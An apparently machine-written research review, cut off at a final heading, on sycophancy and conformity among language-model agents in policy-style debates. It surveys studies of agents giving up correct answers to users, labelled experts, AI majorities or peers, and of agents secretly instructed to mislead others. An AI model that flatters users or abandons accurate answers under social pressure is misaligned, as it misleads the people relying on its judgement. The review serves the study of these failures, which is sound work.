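An agent that always answered "incorrect", without reading the question, would score 100% in this experiment. Any change that makes agents more likely to contradict the user therefore raises accuracy, whether or not it improves their judgement.

How much this matters depends on how often a real user is wrong. Suppose a prompt makes agents x points more likely to reject the user's claim, whether or not the claim is true, and the user is wrong in a share w of cases. The agents gain x points on the wrong claims and lose x on the right ones, so overall accuracy changes by x(2w − 1). If x is 10, accuracy rises by 10 points when the user is always wrong, as here, stays the same when the user is wrong half the time, and falls by 4 points when the user is an official who is right 70% of the time.

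Rabbani and colleagues found that attributing claims to a speaker changed the verdicts they collected a great deal but changed overall accuracy by less than 2 points, presumably because gains on some claims offset losses on others. In a test where every speaker was wrong, the same shift would have appeared as a large change in accuracy.

The harder question is whether real remedies make models resist correct answers as well as wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested this with peers instead of a user. They measured resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the peers are all wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are all right. Asking models to reflect before committing to an answer raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and cut receptivity by 15.3. They then wrote their own prompt, which favoured neither the majority nor the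 model's earlier answer and asked only for a decision on the merits. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and cut receptivity by 10.7.

Having models work through the question before answering was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physical science, where the models could often derive the answer. It improved neither in subjects that rely on recall. An agent might use this method to check an official's forecast of toll revenue, but it can't calculate whether she is right that the toll is fair.

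The trade-off looks similar with users. Shapira and colleagues gave models false suggestions on questions they had answered correctly and true suggestions on questions they had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also resisted the same suggestion when it came from a source described as trustworthy, adopting it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The gap between the two models could arise because they differ in how sure they are of their first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also added instructions against sycophancy to each model. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to accept what the reliable source said. Across the commercial models, the decline in accepting the user's suggestions and the decline in accepting the reliable source's had a correlation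 of 0.87.

The rankings of Kasprova and colleagues may escape some of this, because they give an agent information about its peers as well as about the user. Suppose two peers each endorse a user's true claims 90% of the time, but the first also endorses 60% of her false claims and the second only 10%. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, the first peer's endorsement raises that chance to 60%, and the second's raises it to 90%. Giving the first peer's endorsement less weight is then correct even when the user is right. An agent that used the labels in this way would become a better judge of users in general.

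The scores can't show whether agents do this, because the researchers computed them only from wrong claims. A model that rejects every claim gets the same best possible score as one that can tell true from false, and its peers would then trust its "incorrect" verdicts even though they carry no information. A simple fix is to make the user right in half of the questions and to count refusals of true claims as well as endorsements of false ones. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) argues for testing both correct and incorrect user beliefs, since following a correct user may be an appropriate update.

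### One word and no argument

The user in this experiment states an opinion once, and the program copies it unchanged into each round, whereas an official in a debate gives reasons, responds to objections and comes back to her point. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, all three models gave way more often to an opinion stated over several rounds than to one stated once, so the six-agent experiment may understate the influence of a persistent person. It may also do so because the user's wrong answer was chosen at random, and some of those answers must have been easy to dismiss. Shapira and colleagues instead used the wrong answer that another model found most plausible, which is closer to a debate with officials, who usually hold views that somebody could sensibly hold.

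Requiring agents to explain their verdicts might also help them resist, because their peers could examine the reasons. The evidence from peers is not very encouraging. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models gave way to wrong peers slightly more often when the peers added a one-line reason to their answer, by 2.1 points on MMLU. Peers who stated their answer with great certainty persuaded models less often than peers who simply stated it. Neither result shows how agents would behave after reading a full argument on each side.

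The one-word format also hides uncertainty, because an agent that has become unsure must still choose "correct" or "incorrect". On a road charge, moving from opposition to "it depends" could matter as much as moving to support. The format records only what an agent says in front of the others. Kasprova and colleagues measured each model's own answer before the discussion but never asked the neutral question again afterwards. Llama 3B may have endorsed the user's C in the last round and still have picked B if asked privately.

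The models were also small and far weaker than those a government would probably use in late 2026. Larger models are not necessarily more resistant. Within the Qwen family, the 32-billion-parameter model almost never sided with a wrong user, but the 14-billion model did so more often than the 3-billion one. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, size did not predict yielding to peers, but more accurate models yielded less. A stronger model should therefore yield less on subjects it knows well. On a policy question, knowing more facts about traffic may protect an agent from accepting a false forecast, but it is less clear that this knowledge would protect the agent's view of what is fair.

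### Using the measures on a policy question

Stance-change sycophancy is the part of this experiment easiest to apply to policy. Computing it takes only the agent's stance when asked alone and its stance after the user has spoken. Kasprova and colleagues point out that it requires no answer key, which is true of the formula, although they needed a key to make sure their users were wrong. An official's panel could be tested the same way by asking the shopkeeper agent about the charge before the official speaks, having her state the opposite view without giving a reason, and counting how often the agent adopts her view. Since she has offered no evidence, most of these changes would be unwarranted. Repeating the run with her opinion reversed would guard against mistaking an agent's tendency towards one answer for sycophancy.

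The rankings are harder to reuse. They distinguish between peers because the six agents ran on six different models, each with its own tendency to agree. In many policy panels one model plays every persona, so the shopkeeper, the cyclist and the economist would start with similar scores unless their personas made some of them more deferential. Someone would have to measure each persona's sycophancy on questions like the one under debate before the labels would be useful to the agents. The wording would also need to change, because an agent told that its peers had supported "the user's incorrect stance" would learn that the official is wrong.

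## The same answer labelled human expert, friend or AI

In the six-agent experiment of Kasprova and colleagues, the agents knew only that the person was the user. Agents in a policy debate may also read that she is a minister, that another speaker is a traffic engineer and that the rest are language models. Two studies from 2026 gave models the same wrong answer and changed only the label on its source. In one, models followed the answer far more often when it was labelled as an expert's than as another model's, while in the other they followed it slightly more often when it was labelled as an AI system's than as a person's.

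### Nine experts who are wrong

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tests Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions. One prompt contains a short passage about the Central Bank of India, the question of whether it is a nationalised bank, and a statement that nine domain experts all answered no. Other versions replace the experts with friends or other language models, and the group has one, three, five or nine members. The members always give the same answer, without reasons. That answer is chosen at random, so it is right about half the time under every label.

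The questions came from three collections, 300 from each. BoolQ tests comprehension of a passage, StrategyQA tests multi-step reasoning, and ETHICS tests moral judgement on short cases. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine. The last column gives the range of the four models' error rates when the prompt mentioned no group.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | Difference | Errors with no group |
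|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (BoolQ) | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 points | 10% to 12% |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 points | 4% to 11% |
| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 points | 13% to 38% |

Nine friends had about the same effect as nine other models, within two percentage points on every collection.

The models followed wrong experts most often on the moral questions. But that count includes answers they would have got wrong anyway, and they also made the most errors on these questions without any group. The expert label added about 25 points on moral questions, only slightly more than on the other two kinds of question. Still, a domain expert's knowledge should count for less on a moral question than on a factual one, and the models did not give it less weight.

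Following nine experts may be reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and experts are right 80% of the time and err independently. One dissenting expert should not change the model's answer, because the odds still favour that answer 9 to 4. Nine should, because together they multiply the odds against it by four to the ninth power, or about 262,000. Real experts share sources and mistakes, so the true factor would be much smaller, but the model had no way to know that the experts' answers were chosen at random. The experiment measures how much weight models give to the word "experts". The evidence that they give it too much is stronger on BoolQ, where they could check the passage, and on moral questions, where it is unclear who the experts would be.

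A model can also lose much of its confidence without changing its one-word answer. Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities behind Llama's answers. On reading questions, attributing a wrong answer to nine experts typically multiplied its odds by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. A model that starts out nearly certain can still give the right answer after a shift this large. Likewise, a shopkeeper agent that still opposes the road charge after an expert has spoken may be much closer to supporting it than its text suggests.

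### One person against one model

In a second experiment, the prompt included one answer from a person and the opposite answer from a language model. The models being tested rarely changed the answers they had given without this information. When the person was described as an expert, the models changed about 7% of their answers on the two sets of factual questions and 13% on moral questions, compared with about 4% and 10% when the person was described as a friend.

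When they did change, the direction depended largely on how the person was labelled. With the expert label, 91% of the changes on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS went towards the person. With the friend label, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so most changes went towards the language model. Llama moved towards the model even when the friend was right. On reading questions, its odds of giving the right answer fell by a factor of about 12 when a correct friend disagreed with a mistaken model.

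The answer had less influence when it was attributed to a friend than to a language model, even though the prompt gave no sign that the language model knew anything about the subject. The word "friend" may suggest somebody who is guessing, and Bajaj and Tiganj did not test a neutral label such as "resident" or "member of the public".

### Seven AI peers or seven human ones

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told each model that it was an AI assistant in a group study with humans and other AI assistants. Before answering a multiple-choice question, the model read seven participants' answers, which all gave the same wrong letter. The researchers had scripted these answers and changed only the label beside each one, "AI assistant" or "human participant". They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on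 nine tasks in reasoning, factual knowledge and comparing the lengths of lines.

The conformity rate is the share of questions on which the model switched to the group's wrong answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly alone. This makes it stricter than the measure in the first table.

| Who gave the answers | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong participants with no label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
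| Seven wrong AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven wrong humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Six wrong AI assistants and one correct human | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| Six wrong humans and one correct AI assistant | 10.2% | 5.1% |

When the models answered immediately, they conformed to a wrong majority about four points more often if it was labelled AI than if it had no label. Labelling the majority human made no reliable difference. The effect was clearer when the two labels were compared directly, with models following the AI majority 5.6 points more often than the human one.

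The preference for AI may have little to do with the competence of machines. The researchers also assigned models to "Group Blue" and gave the participants meaningless colours. Models followed a wrong majority of their own colour 16.4% of the time and one of the other colour 4.2% of the time. A similar bias towards their own group could explain why models followed other AI assistants more, but it would not explain why the rate didn't drop sharply for human majorities, as it did for the other colour.

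Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for that. Training may teach models to take human input seriously, which would offset the penalty for outsiders. Or the models may have assumed that the participants with no label were human, since most studies have human participants. If so, the 13.3% already applies to a human crowd, and adding the word "human" changed nothing. They also point out that preference training alone doesn't explain the result well, because a model trained to agree with people should follow human majorities most.

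Such labels may matter less when the agents have a stake in the decision. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a bare group label led agents to favour their own group by 6 to 9 points when they allocated points to others. Once the agents could keep points for themselves, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. A partner's individual reputation also outweighed the label when the model could keep track of it. A human official who has been right in earlier rounds might therefore gain more from her record than she loses by not being an AI.

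### A lone human who is right

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer. They went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. In Soffer and colleagues' study, conformity instead rose from 17.4% to 20.0% when one human answered correctly against six wrong AI assistants, even though the wrong majority was smaller.

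That particular rise is uncertain, because its margin of error almost reaches zero and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. The evidence for the pattern is stronger across all three kinds of label (colours, AI or human, and the model's family), where a correct answer from outside the majority's and the model's own group raised conformity by 4.6 points on average.

Kumarappan and Mujoo found that one correct dissenter almost eliminated the influence of a three-member panel, though the dissenter did not belong to a rival group. But in Soffer and colleagues' tests without labels, a single dissenter among seven slightly lowered conformity in the four largest models and raised it in five of the eight smaller ones. The smaller models mostly dropped the wrong answer only when correct answers came close to a majority. A resident who objects alone to a panel of seven agents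 may therefore change little, even if he is right.

Reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. It halved conformity to the unlabelled majority, and labelling the majority as AI or human then made no reliable difference. A lone correct human now slightly lowered conformity to the AI majority, from 8.1% to 6.9%. Agents in a policy debate usually write paragraphs before taking a position, so the figures for immediate answers probably overstate how much such labels would affect these agents.

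There are two reasons for caution. First, the tasks had answers that a model could often work out, and Hussain and Nielbo found that working through a question helped only in subjects of that kind. Second, Soffer and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often leaves out the cue that changed its answer, so an agent could still respond to a label without mentioning it.

### Expertise more than humanity

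The two studies are consistent if models give weight to signs of credibility and being human is only a weak sign. This is an inference, since neither study compared the two directly. Answers labelled as coming from friends had no more influence than those labelled as coming from other models, and the label "human participant" did not raise conformity either, but "domain experts" raised it a great deal.

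Another test by Soffer and colleagues supports this reading. They described the AI participants as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", or as audited or unaudited, and in some runs told the model nothing about its own status. Models conformed to a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when it had the credential, 6.2% when it lacked the credential, and 13.3% when participants had no label. Yet a safety credential does not show that a system can classify a hypothesis about plant growth. Credentials also outweighed group loyalty. Models that were told they lacked the credential followed a wrong majority 18.9% of the time when the majority had it and 11.8% when it did not.

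No condition in Bajaj and Tiganj's study mentions a language model with expertise in the subject. They call their sources human experts, but their sample prompts say only "domain experts". If nine "AI systems specialised in banking law" proved as influential as nine domain experts, the effect would clearly come from expertise. If they proved much less influential, being human would matter after all, but only in combination with expertise.

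In neither study was the human also the user. In the first, the user reports what others answered and states no opinion. In the second, the human is only listed among the participants. The results therefore cover the influence of a person in the transcript, but not any deference a model shows someone because it is trained to serve them as its user. The earlier comparison by Shapira and colleagues found that users influenced models more than neutral third parties did, and that authorities had the most influence. This suggests that being the user and appearing to be an expert are separate sources of influence.

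### A minister, an engineer and a plumber

Suppose three people join the agents' debate on the congestion charge, and the program introduces them as a transport minister, a traffic engineer and a plumber who drives into the centre every day. This example extrapolates from the two studies, neither of which tested this setting.

The engineer is the closest to the domain expert, so the agents would probably follow him most readily. Some of that deference would be warranted when he forecasts traffic. But the results on ETHICS suggest that the agents would give his title about as much weight if he also said the charge was fair to small businesses, although his title is weak evidence about fairness.

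The effect of the minister's title is harder to predict, because neither study used a political office as a label. A model might treat her title as a sign of expertise, or as a sign that she has a policy to defend. If she is the person typing into the program, the agents also receive her words as the user's. The effect may also depend on who mentions the title. Wang and colleagues found that users who claimed expertise for themselves gained almost no extra agreement, while Bajaj and Tiganj found a large effect when the prompt reported that experts had answered. A program that prints "Minister for Transport" above each of her messages might therefore give her more influence than she would get by mentioning her job herself.

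The plumber is closest to the friend or the human participant. The agents may give his remarks no more weight than another agent's, and if he disagrees with the economist agent, they may side with the economist. This failure is the opposite of sycophancy, and it could be just as serious in a public consultation, since he knows better than any agent what the charge would cost him. A developer who tested the panel only with remarks like his would think the agents were independent and might never notice how they treat the engineer.

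A better test would show the agents the same sentence, such as "the charge is fair to people who drive for a living", under each of the three titles, under no title and under "AI transport analyst", then repeat all five runs with the opposite sentence. If the agents change their stance on a question of fairness because of the title alone, the change is hard to justify. On a forecast, it is reasonable for them to treat the engineer and the plumber somewhat differently, and the test would measure only the size of that difference.

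### Hiding who said what

If labels distort a debate, a developer can remove them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tried this with a different kind of label, which separates an agent's own previous answer from a peer's. The standard prompt marks the agent's own answer as "your most recent opinion". Their anonymised version lists both answers in random order as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

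They model an agent as holding a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading the two texts adds to those amounts, and the agent then picks an answer with a probability proportional to its total. Let a be its prior belief in its own answer and b its prior belief in the peer's. Let u be the weight it adds to an answer for being its own, v the weight it adds for being a peer's, and T the sum of all beliefs after the update. When the two disagree:

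- Probability of adopting the peer's answer = (b + v) / T
- Probability of keeping its own answer = (a + u) / T
- Difference between the two = [(b − a) + (v − u)] / T

The first part of the difference, b − a, comes from what the agent believes about the question. The second, v − u, comes only from the labels. In an invented example, a is 3, b is 1, u is 1, v is 3 and T is 8. The agent then has a 50% chance of switching, although it began with three times as much belief in its own answer as in the other. Without labels, it cannot tell which text is its own, so both get the same weight, say 2. It now switches 37.5% of the time and stays 62.5%. Removing the labels therefore moves the gap between switching and staying from 0 to −25 percentage points, and the size of that change is the identity bias, (v − u) / T.

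Choi and colleagues measured this change in debates among five agents, each of which read one peer's answer, using five models and four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels made agents favour the peer. The effect was largest for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions, where it adopted a disagreeing peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without. Because the peers were copies of the same model, agents had no general reason to trust a peer's answer over their own.

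Without labels, this Qwen model switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one 15% less often. That is a better trade-off than the remedies that made models resist everybody achieved. Anonymity seems to make agents less deferential, but accuracy stayed largely unchanged across the models and question sets. Choi and colleagues had expected this, because hiding a label gives the agents no new evidence.

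Anonymity could also remove information that agents should use. To check, the researchers compared how often agents followed a peer with a doctor persona and one with a general assistant persona on the medical questions. Agents followed the doctor less often (52% against 64%), and anonymity cut both rates by exactly a third. This may not conflict with the strong effect of experts in the yes-or-no tests, because the standard prompt printed in the paper does not name a peer's persona. The agents probably had no "doctor" label to defer to, and the two personas were about equally accurate. The rates also match 12/23 and 9/14 to four digits, so they may come from very few disagreements.

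In a policy debate, removing titles from the transcript would probably help most with remarks about values and least with forecasts, where the agents have some reason to know who is an engineer. Removing titles may not conceal the official. If her messages arrive as the user's, the model can recognize them without a name, and a remark such as "my department has already costed this" identifies her anyway.

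### Model names in a political pipeline

One study, *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026), has tested the effect of hiding agents' identities when they judge political material. It used TRUST, a system that scores political statements for quality of argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal, each from −2 to +2. Three agents, called advocates, score each statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable standpoint. If their scores differ enough, each advocate reads the other two's scores and reasons, along with the names of the models behind them, and may revise its own scores.

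The 30 statements included claims about minimum wages, rent control and asylum. In three versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2 played all three advocates. A fourth version used one of each. Dietrich measured how far each advocate moved towards the average score of the other two. For example, an advocate moves one point if it scores an argument +1, the others average 0, and it then revises its score to 0.

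A name can reach the advocates through the other advocates' scores or through a fact-checking model that supplies background before the first round. Hiding names only in the scores changed the movement by less than 0.02 points. Hiding them in both places reduced the movement by 0.030 for Claude, 0.037 for Gemini and 0.087 for GPT, but increased it by 0.031 for the mixed panel. Dietrich concludes that mixed panels are more robust to identity bias and that hiding names in only one place can mislead.

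The data are too noisy to support the first conclusion. Dietrich notes that none of the differences is statistically significant. He also ran the version with visible names twice under the same conditions, and the two runs differed by 0.062 for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed panel, at least as much as hiding the names changed the results for those panels. Only GPT's reduction clearly exceeds this variation. The point about routes is still sensible for a panel with an official in it, because deleting "Minister for Transport" from the transcript achieves little if the agents can learn from the opening brief whose proposal it is.

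Most of the movement did not depend on names. With every name hidden, advocates still moved 0.21 points towards the others with Claude, 0.43 with Gemini and 0.57 with GPT. Some of this could be warranted, since the advocates had read each other's reasons. Some could be chance, because an advocate whose first score was unusually high or low would tend to move back towards the others if it scored again. No human took part, and the advocates judged how well a statement was argued, not whether the policy was good.

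Assigning roles to the advocates did not guarantee that they would disagree. On the ten statements with the clearest ideological slant, the three GPT-5.2 advocates differed enough to trigger a second round in only 10 of 50 runs, compared with 36 for Claude and 47 for Gemini.

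## Agents that give way to one another

An agent can drop its position even when no person takes part in the debate. Suppose the shopkeeper agent has come to support the official's congestion charge. In the next round, the other agents read its new position alongside hers, and they may change theirs too. Researchers have studied this effect of agents on one another in debates without people. One agent's change can lead a panel to follow, but many changes have little to do with the other agents, and some are improvements.

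### From one convert to a majority

Wynn and colleagues found that agents in groups of three abandoned a right answer most often when neither of the other two agreed with them. A concession therefore adds a voice to one side and takes support away from whoever remains on the other. If only the shopkeeper agent and a delivery-driver agent oppose the charge, the shopkeeper's concession leaves the driver alone.

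Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured how many misleading agents it takes to sway another agent. One agent had to choose an answer after reading the answers and reasons of five others. The researchers secretly instructed between none and all of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, coped with one or two misleading agents, but accuracy fell sharply at three, when the misleading agents became a majority. With five, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 fell below 10%. Accuracy also fell when the misleading agents ran on a stronger model, and when a single misleading agent argued at greater length for the same wrong answer.

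Following three agents out of five can be sensible, since the deciding agent had no reason to suspect deceit. Deference is harder to defend when the question contains the information needed to answer it. On such questions, which Ko and colleagues took from a test of social bias, accuracy began to fall with the first misleading agent, though more gradually. The experiment cannot separate good judgement from deference much further because, like the one by Kasprova and colleagues, it applies pressure only towards wrong answers.

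### Debates that end without the right answer

Yao and colleagues treat agreement between agents as sycophancy when an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned job. A debater's job is to keep an accurate position when others disagree, and a judge's job is to assess the answers independently.

Their main measure starts from debates in which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right:

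- Disagreement collapse rate = (those debates that do not end with every agent giving the right answer) / (all those debates)

When a judge decides, the rate is instead the share of disagreements in which the judge picks a wrong answer. The debates ran for five rounds on common-sense questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. The table gives the rates for panels in which every agent ran on the same model, either Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B.

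| Panel | MMLU-Pro, no judge | MMLU-Pro, judge | Common sense, no judge | Common sense, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen agents | 63% | 46% | 82% | 41% |
| Three Qwen agents | 32% | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| Two Llama agents | 62% | 37% | 86% | 41% |
| Three Llama agents | 37% | 31% | 49% | 39% |

The collapse rates without a judge overstate how often agents gave way, because they include debates in which two agents each defended their first answer for five rounds. In a debate about a road charge, lasting disagreement might be the panel's most useful result.

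Without a judge, panels of three collapsed far less often than pairs, and Yao and colleagues suggest that more agents make a debate more resilient. Part of the difference may come from how the agents' initial answers are split. A disagreeing pair starts with one agent on each side, whereas a right answer among three agents often starts with two supporters, so even agents that blindly followed the majority would end up right more often. A third agent doesn't help in this way when the majority starts out wrong.

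To check whether agents were yielding or learning, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the exchanges and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On the common-sense questions, agents with higher scores also abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The score depends on the reasons agents write, because reasons separate a warranted revision from sycophancy. But an agent that accepts a good argument in one sentence may look like an echo, while one that yields to pressure may write a paragraph of justification. A weak model might also echo more and abandon more right answers without either causing the other.

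Yao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using prompts that set an agent's agreeableness at one of eight levels. At the lowest level, the agent was told to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. At the highest, its prompt included "Your primary goal is to please other agents". Two Qwen agents did worst on common-sense questions when both were highly agreeable, but their accuracy only ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% over 45 combinations. The widest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for a Llama agent and a Qwen agent on MMLU-Pro. The best combinations generally mixed agreeable and stubborn agents. Yao and colleagues chose the best and worst combinations after seeing the results, so chance probably widened these gaps.

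Judges fail by endorsing a wrong answer because it is well phrased or confident, whereas debaters fail by giving up a right one. Judges with higher sycophancy scores chose wrong answers more often, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.64. Yet telling a judge to be sycophantic barely changed the results, possibly because a judge cannot please two debaters who disagree. A judge could please an official who had made her preference known, but these debates included no such person.

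### A reward for being right

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They chart these changes without giving the exact rates, but they do report accuracy. In one case, the accuracy of a majority vote of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents on MMLU fell from 40% to 28% after debate. But on school mathematics, debate helped six of the ten groupings. Raw counts of changes also make debate look worse for strong agents, because they have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

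They then tried to make the agents care more about being right than about agreeing. The idea came from political science research, in which people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for correct ones. In the new prompt, they promised each agent a fixed payoff for every right answer and told it to maximise its total. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

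Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain why debates fail. The comparison with human respondents suggests one reason why the prompt promising a reward failed. Partisans may know the right answer, and payment gives them a reason to say it. An agent that treats the others' answers as evidence may already be trying to answer correctly, and a promised reward does not help it identify which agents are right. On this reading, which the experiment did not test, agents change some of their answers because they trust other agents that are wrong.

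### Answering again without the others

Agents sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, as Hao and colleagues found with copies of GPT-4o. In another condition of their experiment, each copy read the others' reasoning as well as their choices. A change counts as the effect of reasoning only if the answer had stayed the same both when the copy reconsidered it alone and when it saw only the others' choices. This helps separate the influence of other agents from instability, although an unstable answer can stay the same on one repeat by luck. It doesn't show whether the reasoning deserved to persuade.

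Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, made a similar comparison for whole panels. They ran ten copies of one small model for three rounds and took a vote. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control, the program replaced this material with agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. In the other, each agent reread only its own previous answer. The mathematics questions were school problems with unusually large numbers, and the exam questions came from hard MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

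| Questions and model | One agent, one attempt | Ten agents, debate | Ten agents, unrelated reasoning | Ten agents, own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exams, Qwen 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exams, Ministral 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
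| Exams, Llama 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in mathematics, but control agents that never read one another did at least as well. In all six comparisons, agents that debated were less accurate than agents that reread their own answers, and they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. The differences for Llama are within the noise, and all but one of the comparisons used only 100 questions.

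The panels also failed in different ways depending on the model. On the exam questions, debate raised agreement among the Qwen agents from 82% to 90% but lowered their accuracy, which fits conformity. In mathematics, the Ministral agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading the others, but agreement among them fell from 55% to 42%, so they seem to have become confused. Counting only lost right answers would make both cases look like sycophancy.

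Bertalanič and Fortuna use that word for a different measure, the rate at which agents adopted the previous round's most common answer. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on the exam questions. The rate ignores whether the majority was right, so it includes warranted revisions. In mathematics, the Qwen agents had a rate of 73%, yet after reading the others they corrected 19% of their wrong answers and changed only 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. When each Qwen agent read two others instead of nine, the rate was still 69%, so showing agents fewer opinions may not do much to stop them from following the majority.

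The researchers also found that at least one of the ten agents often had the right answer when the vote went wrong. On the exam questions, at least one Llama agent was right 69% of the time, but the panel was right only 45% of the time. The researchers interpreted the difference as knowledge that the panel discarded. With ten agents and four options, though, some agent will often pick the right answer by guessing.

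### The corrections that debate makes

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) count both collapses, where the majority starts right and ends wrong, and corrections, where it starts wrong and ends right. In one example, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. The majority was right on 152 questions before the debate and 151 after it, with six collapses and five corrections.

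Preventing agents from giving way to one another also prevents them from correcting mistakes. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 saved debates and kept the first majority answer each time, as if no agent had been allowed to change its mind. This prevented 251 collapses, in which a correct majority turned wrong, but lost 804 corrections, so accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the first answer would be better only if one collapse did more harm than losing about three corrections.

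Models differ greatly in the balance between giving way and learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Claude lost 2.2%. One Qwen model lost almost half of its correct majorities. The number of changes is therefore of little use for telling whether a panel is giving way or learning.

The researchers also tested whether social pressure causes collapse. Before the debates, they asked each model questions again with a counterargument, either from a single source or backed by two other agents. Across 14 models, those that changed their answers more often in response also collapsed more often in debate, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The additional effect of having two agents back the counterargument had almost no correlation with collapse (0.02). The models that collapsed more often were those that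 easily changed their answers after any objection, and they tended to be less accurate to begin with. Six of the 14 were Qwen models, which limits the evidence, but it still counts against treating every collapse as deference to a group.

Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision, in which each agent reread only its own answer, starting both from the same saved first answers. Private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, the opposite of what Bertalanič and Fortuna found. But that comparison counted tied votes as wrong. When the researchers instead gave each tie the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. Three agents that revise alone can easily end with three different answers, while debaters tend to converge on one, so much of debate's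 advantage here probably came from breaking ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels of ten broke ties by confidence, which may be why debate had no such advantage in their study.

### Softer words and the same choice

All of these studies need questions with known correct answers. Qian's study instead used survey questions that have none, and it tested newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents reported strong agreement with 71% to 96% of the messages they answered when told to seek common ground, and with 10% to 19% when told to test positions harshly. In debates between two agents, however, an agent changed its chosen option in only 4% to 5% of turns.

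Many pairs probably had no disagreement to settle, which would keep this figure low. Qian therefore ran a version in which one agent received a private instruction to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The agents facing this opposition disagreed in 76% of their replies, up from 26% without the instruction, but they changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%. The opposition did weaken Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own earlier statement, which averaged 6.8 on a seven-point scale after neutral filler text and 5.5 after the forced objection. Support from Inkling, a second open-weight model, hardly changed.

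Agents changed their chosen option mostly when they strongly agreed with a message that had challenged them. Every such concession between GPT-5.6 agents came with a new choice, as did about half of those between agents from different developers, though each group had only 16 to 20 cases. One revision looks warranted, because the other agent had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had overlooked. Qian records whether positions change and makes no claim about whether they should, so the measures alone cannot distinguish such a case from sycophancy.

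Agents also seem to hold to an answer once they have stated it. Qwen3.8-27B assigned a 46% probability to the option it had chosen when given only the question, and 93% when the prompt included its own first answer. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. But the agents in the exam studies also usually saw their earlier answers and still changed them, so this does not always keep agents from giving way. Qian's agents were stronger models and faced questions on which no argument could prove them wrong.

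### Rewriting the question

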